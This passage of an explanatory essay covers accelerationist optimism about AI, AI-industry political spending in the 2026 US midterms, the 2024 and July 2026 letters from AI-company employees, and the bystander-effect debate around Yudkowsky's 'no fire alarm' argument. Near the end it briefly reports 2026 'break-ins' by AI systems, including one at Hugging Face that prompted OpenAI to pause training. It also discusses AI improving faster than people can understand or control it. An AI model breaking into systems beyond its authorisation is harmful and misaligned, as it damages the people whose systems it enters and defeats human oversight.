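Many people who adopted the label probably never accepted all this. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, e/acc attracted Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, and some sympathisers put "e/acc" beside their names online. The article describes the movement as clearer about what it opposed, chiefly AI safety and effective altruism, than about what it wanted.

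Its word for opponents was "decel", short for decelerationist, with an echo of "incel". Studio Dirt lists it beside "doomers" and "safetycels". The writer at 404 Media expected to be called a decel for criticising the manifesto, although he said he was a fan of technology. The word groups people who want to ban AI with people who want to test it first, and makes both sound ridiculous. Anders Sandberg would have called this social silliness. "Doomer" similarly groups people who put the risk at 5 per cent with those who put it at 99.

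### High hopes and high alarm

The affect heuristic predicts that people who see large benefits in a technology will see small risks. Andreessen seems to fit, since he calls AI possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created and puts the chance that it will kill everyone at zero. Yet he also thinks AI would be extremely dangerous under Chinese control. If his optimism came simply from liking AI, he would see less risk there too, so his belief that AI has no goals probably explains more of it. Cowen expected a lot of disruption, even though he thought the benefits would be larger. The founders of e/acc fit the heuristic worst, because they disagree with people who fear catastrophe about what counts as a risk.

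Other enthusiasts contradict the prediction. According to Fortune (2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, responded to the manifesto by saying that he was a techno-optimist too, and that this did not require ignoring the risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68 per cent of researchers thought superhuman AI more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The more powerful people expect AI to become, the more reason they have to raise their estimates of both good and extremely bad outcomes.

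The best-known people who combine optimism about AI with concern about catastrophe run AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in 2024 that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote the same year that AI would bring massive prosperity. Both had signed the 2023 statement about extinction, and in September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development.

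Andreessen read this combination as vanity. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin", and told readers to watch what the builders of AI did and ignore what they said. Others, like LeCun, suspect it is a sales technique. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (Maréchal, 2026) calls talk of superintelligence speculative hype and notes that SpaceX used it to attract investors when the company went public in June 2026. Maréchal also thinks the hype rests on a real set of beliefs, so on her account a person could be both sincere and selling something.

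Some evidence suggests that the warnings are sincere. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no such product to sell then, though the warning later helped OpenAI attract staff and donors. Amodei has given money to support his views. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* names him as a funder of Public First, which spent more than $63 million in the 2026 American elections to promote stricter regulation.

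But Andreessen's bootleggers also wanted regulation. In October 2026 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #191* that Anthropic had been showing Congress a draft bill similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act but weaker. A company might do this to get rules it could easily live with, or to get a bill that had a chance of passing. When OpenAI announced a pause in training, Shapira's *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?* discussed whether the pause was "just PR" and whether a slowdown might help the leading companies.

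Emad Mostaque, who co-founded the image-generation company Stability AI, is particularly hard to judge because his fear may be why he is building AI, or it may be part of the pitch. In *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, an interview with Shapira, he put the chance of doom at 50% and presented the open-source AI that his new company is building as a way to lower it. He did sign the 2023 letter asking for a pause, when he still ran a company that a pause might have affected.

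A company's sincerity would be easier to judge if it accepted a restriction that hurt it more than it hurt its rivals. A company that refused might still be sincere, because its executives may believe Geoffrey Hinton's "normal excuse" that somebody else would build the technology anyway.

### The optimists in politics by 2026

E/acc began as an online movement, but some of its sympathisers were wealthy. Extropic raised $14.1 million, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in political donations in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans.

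Andreessen also backed Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation of AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed it too, although the company's head had warned of extinction. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* relays a report that Brockman withdrew from a further $25 million donation in September 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
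|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 (two races undecided) | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The figures come from NDTV Profit, which points out that many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. Leading the Future's clearest success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. In November most of its candidates in close races lost, including Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for Senate in South Carolina. She lost despite $4.8 million from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked committee, in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

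Voters had turned against the industry by the 2026 midterms, and two-thirds said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises anger about data centres, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the committees changed tactics in response. In October 2023 the columnist Ezra Klein had warned that the accelerationists' contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth (as noted in Fortune). There was a backlash, but few of these voters can have read the manifesto, and they had local complaints of their own.

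The optimists still had allies in Washington. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes presidential adviser David Sacks attacking a "Doomer Industrial Complex". It also quotes a White House memo that accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families". Leading the Future said it would keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

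Their public language had become milder in some places. On 1 January 2026 a16z reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's 2023 conversation about the manifesto and restated its case that technology brings growth and abundance. But when Leading the Future announced new spending on Senate races in September, its strategist Zac Moffatt spoke of "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities" without accusing anyone of murder.

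## The AI company employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the American government to prepare for a slowdown in AI development, in case one became necessary. Their short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is about automated AI research, in which AI systems design better AI systems. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to this, and that AI might then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together, so the signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier [the most capable systems] of automated AI development".

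Many of the signatories worked for direct competitors. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and smaller firms such as Thinking Machines and Inherent. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). These figures don't measure what share of the companies' employees agreed, because those who didn't sign may have objected, been cautious or been on holiday.

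The letter's modest request helps explain its long list of signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they asked for groundwork rather than an immediate slowdown. They also wrote of "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written of a pause, and they did not spell out the threat to human existence. People who thought the danger remote could therefore sign alongside people who thought it imminent.

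Some signed with serious doubts. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. His colleague Leo Gao, by contrast, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people would have to slow the race towards it to survive.

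OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic told CNN it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, although senior people at both had signed. Gold opens by saying that the employees are urging the government to slow AI down, which is more than they asked for.

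### The thirteen who signed in 2024

Two years earlier, on 4 June 2024, a much smaller group of 13 current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

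They asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies should not forbid staff to criticise them over risks, or punish critics by interfering with money they had already earned. Companies should set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. They should let employees raise concerns in public, as long as the employees protected trade secrets. If those channels failed, companies should not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks.

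| | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 13 | 1,134 at launch, 1,324 by 2 August |
| Current employees | 5 | All |
| OpenAI staff | Four, all anonymous | Included the chief scientist, by name |
| Asked for action by | AI companies | The US government |
| Main request | Freedom to criticise employers over risks | Tools for slowing development if necessary |
| Human extinction | Mentioned as a possible result | Not mentioned |

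The difference reflects whether signing meant criticising an employer, as well as how much safer it had become to worry aloud. The 2024 signatories accused their employers of having financial reasons to avoid oversight. They said they feared retaliation, and confidentiality agreements stopped them from taking their concerns outside the company. Embarrassment was probably a smaller problem, since the heads of their companies had signed a statement about extinction the year before. In 2026 employees could sign without criticising their employer, and some signed alongside their chief executive. It is unknown how many of the 2026 signatories would have signed the 2024 demands.

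Gao's comment is better evidence of a change than the number of signatures. He worked at OpenAI, gave his name and job title, and described the world as locked in a "deadly race". The personal comments on the website were optional, so he could have signed without writing one.

### The smoke-filled room

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted that people would not feel safe treating the danger as urgent until it was almost too late to matter. He began with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, published as *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), in which smoke entered a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

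Latané and Darley also put three real participants together, with no actors, in eight groups. In five of the groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each participant had behaved as people did when alone, the chance that at least one of the three would report it would have been

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%.

The actual figure was three groups out of eight, or 38 per cent. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is too wide for bad luck to explain.

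The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that most others hold a different opinion from their own. Each student feels uneasy but tries to look calm while checking the others' faces. The others do the same, so each concludes that nobody else is worried. The groups without actors show this better, because the actors' calm was part of the experiment and hid no worry.

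Yudkowsky thinks the students stayed silent because they were afraid of looking foolish. In her 2021 reply to his essay, Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, notes that Latané and Darley leaned towards a simpler explanation, that people who see others relaxing decide the smoke is harmless. The difference matters for AI because an engineer who privately fears a catastrophe needs some assurance that colleagues won't laugh, while one who has concluded from their calm that there is no danger needs evidence. Many of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 fell into neither group, because they thought somebody else was handling the problem.

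*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined studies from the 1960s to 2010. It confirmed that people are generally less likely to help when others are present, but found that this doesn't happen in certain dangerous emergencies.

### No alarm for AGI

Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm helps mainly by creating common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. He thought an alarm was weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but that people still leave when they hear one because they know nobody will think them cowardly. In his view, no development in AI would ever serve as a fire alarm for AGI. Each new achievement would be like the smoke, and somebody could always argue that it meant little.

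He offered readers a way to check whether they were waiting for evidence or for permission. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a given number of years, but feels too uncertain to act. She can imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If she would then feel comfortable acting, her hesitation had little to do with when AGI will arrive, because her estimate hasn't changed.

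Yudkowsky thought experts would not sound the alarm either, because they often fail to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Like Rutherford's "moonshine", this example is famous because the expert was wrong. Yudkowsky conceded that other people had said "fifty years" and been right, but he argued that the two situations feel the same to anyone in them.

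At a conference where well-known AI researchers were agreeing that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One answer was that AI would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on a test in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. A few months later a system reached about 70 per cent, which did not disprove the prediction. But the silence suggests that the panel had been much surer of the general claim than of any specific prediction that followed from it. Yudkowsky thought they were mostly saying what their colleagues expected to hear.

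Grace agreed with about half of this but thought he had misunderstood fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was ringing. She also cited a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. If people don't reliably leave when an alarm rings, they can hardly be relying on alarms to escape danger. Grace thought concern normally spreads more slowly, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early, which makes it easier for others to do the same. She did not claim that this would be fast enough for AI.

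### The letter as a test

The letter counts against part of Yudkowsky's prediction. He expected the heads of prestigious AI research groups to go on ridiculing the worry even when only the last piece of AGI was missing. Yann LeCun has continued to ridicule it, but the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the head of Anthropic signed the letter. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. This is close to the kind of common knowledge that Yudkowsky thought no event could create.

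But the two men are referring to knowledge of different things. After the letter, everyone in the industry could know that many colleagues thought a slowdown might one day be needed. Yudkowsky had made the narrower claim that people would never agree that AGI was near and that it was time to act. That claim has held so far, because the signatories did not agree on this, and Sawyer wasn't even sure that pacing would do more good than harm.

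He also made an exception by allowing that the signs might become blatant "very soon before the end". He can say that the letter was one of those signs if AGI arrives in 2027, but if AGI takes another thirty years, the letter will show that people could speak up in good time.

He seems to have overlooked that people can create common knowledge on purpose. He was looking for a development in AI that would create it, but the organisers did so with a list of names. Because 1,134 names appeared together, nobody had to go first in public. This is closer to Grace's account. On that account, the people who signed in 2024 would be among those who faced embarrassment early, though there is no direct evidence that they influenced later signers.

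It also means that a long list can form without any change of opinion. In a company of 100 people, one might be willing to sign alone, another once one colleague has signed, a third once two have, and so on. The first signature then leads to all 100. If the first person leaves, nobody signs, although the other 99 haven't changed their minds. The jump from 13 names to 1,134 therefore can't show how far opinion moved between 2024 and 2026.

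### Why worry became respectable

AI researchers were talking freely about catastrophe well before July 2026. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* summarises Alex Reisner's report for The Atlantic from the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego. Reisner found many people there speaking in grand terms about the risks of AGI, including Bengio, who put catastrophic harms three to 20 years away. Reisner complained that Bengio did not mention how fake videos were already affecting public debate.

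The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar criticism in a keynote speech, "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" She thought researchers gave too much attention to AGI, which has no agreed definition and may never exist, and too little to harms such as chatbot addiction. An audience member objected that those harms were already well known. "I don't really see these discussions", she replied, and said she kept hearing people weigh mass unemployment against human extinction.

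If Tufekci was right, the conference was like the smoke-filled room in reverse. Extinction had become normal to discuss in public, while many researchers, as Cian O'Donovan's survey suggests, mainly had other worries. Reisner himself thought that many developers were concerned with tangible problems while prominent people talked about imagined ones. A newcomer at NeurIPS could easily have overestimated how many colleagues feared extinction. But Tufekci's criticism is about how researchers divide their attention. Neglecting a danger from chatbots doesn't make a danger from automated research any smaller, and the latter doesn't depend on an agreed definition of AGI.

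One reason for the change since 2024 is that AI improved a great deal. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years measuring what AI systems can do, called the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also of Google, wrote that the speed of progress surprised her every few months, however often she revised her predictions. By de Blanc's rule, someone who is always surprised in the same direction has not revised enough, so her comment is a reason to expect faster progress than she does. Only 76 of the first 1,171 signatories chose to publish remarks, so these may not be typical, but they are consistent with the letter, whose whole argument depends on how close companies are to automating research.

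The summer's break-ins by AI systems gave a vivid example of the danger a week before the letter appeared. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman calls the break-in at Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and says it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He also argues that society might need time to "harden" against what the new systems could do. But the incidents can't explain the mood at NeurIPS months earlier, and the signatories' statement does not mention them.

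Seeing colleagues' names must also have influenced decisions to sign. An engineer at OpenAI who saw the chief scientist on the list had little reason to fear looking foolish. He might also have felt some pressure to sign, in which case his signature is weaker evidence of what he thinks. Pluralistic ignorance can make a minority view seem universal as well as hide a worry that most people share.

Company interest also helps explain why companies would endorse the letter. It committed OpenAI and Anthropic to nothing, and an international effort would restrain their rivals as well as themselves. Willison notes that Anthropic had been absent from an earlier letter about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's output, though the company said it had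 never called for a ban on open-weight models. A business that sells access to its own models has an obvious reason to hold such views. But company interest does not explain Gao's remarks about survival well, because they do not help OpenAI's reputation.

Better AI is probably the main reason more technologists were worried by 2026. The letter's careful wording and senior signatories then made it less risky to say so, and the incidents ensured that people outside the industry would listen. In Sandle's November survey, a majority wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work, which went well beyond the letter's requests.

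### A prisoner's dilemma

Once people in the smoke-filled room learn that the others are worried too, they all want to leave, and nobody gains by staying behind. AI companies are in a different position, which Axios compares to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it can take the lead if the rival slows down and keep up if the rival races. Both therefore race, even though each knows that the other would prefer not to.

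To solve this problem, companies need not only common knowledge but also a way to check what their competitors are doing and a penalty for anyone who cheats, so the signatories asked a government for tools. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already called for an international body to set standards for new models. Gold reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea.

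On 12 September Amodei took the argument further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Letting evaluators in is much less of a burden on a company than slowing down, but it would help outsiders notice if a company broke a later agreement to slow down. Musk and Hassabis also agreed with Amodei. A 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause had led no company to stop, so it was new for the heads of rival companies to say publicly that they might need to slow down together.

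Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not think the whole industry needed to slow down, although Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July letter. His dissent matters more than one vote in five, because in a prisoner's dilemma one large company that keeps racing gives the others a reason to race too.

President Trump, whose government the signatories had petitioned, also refused to slow AI development. They had asked only for the means to slow it, which a government could build and never use. But a president who has ruled out slowing down has no obvious reason to fund those means.
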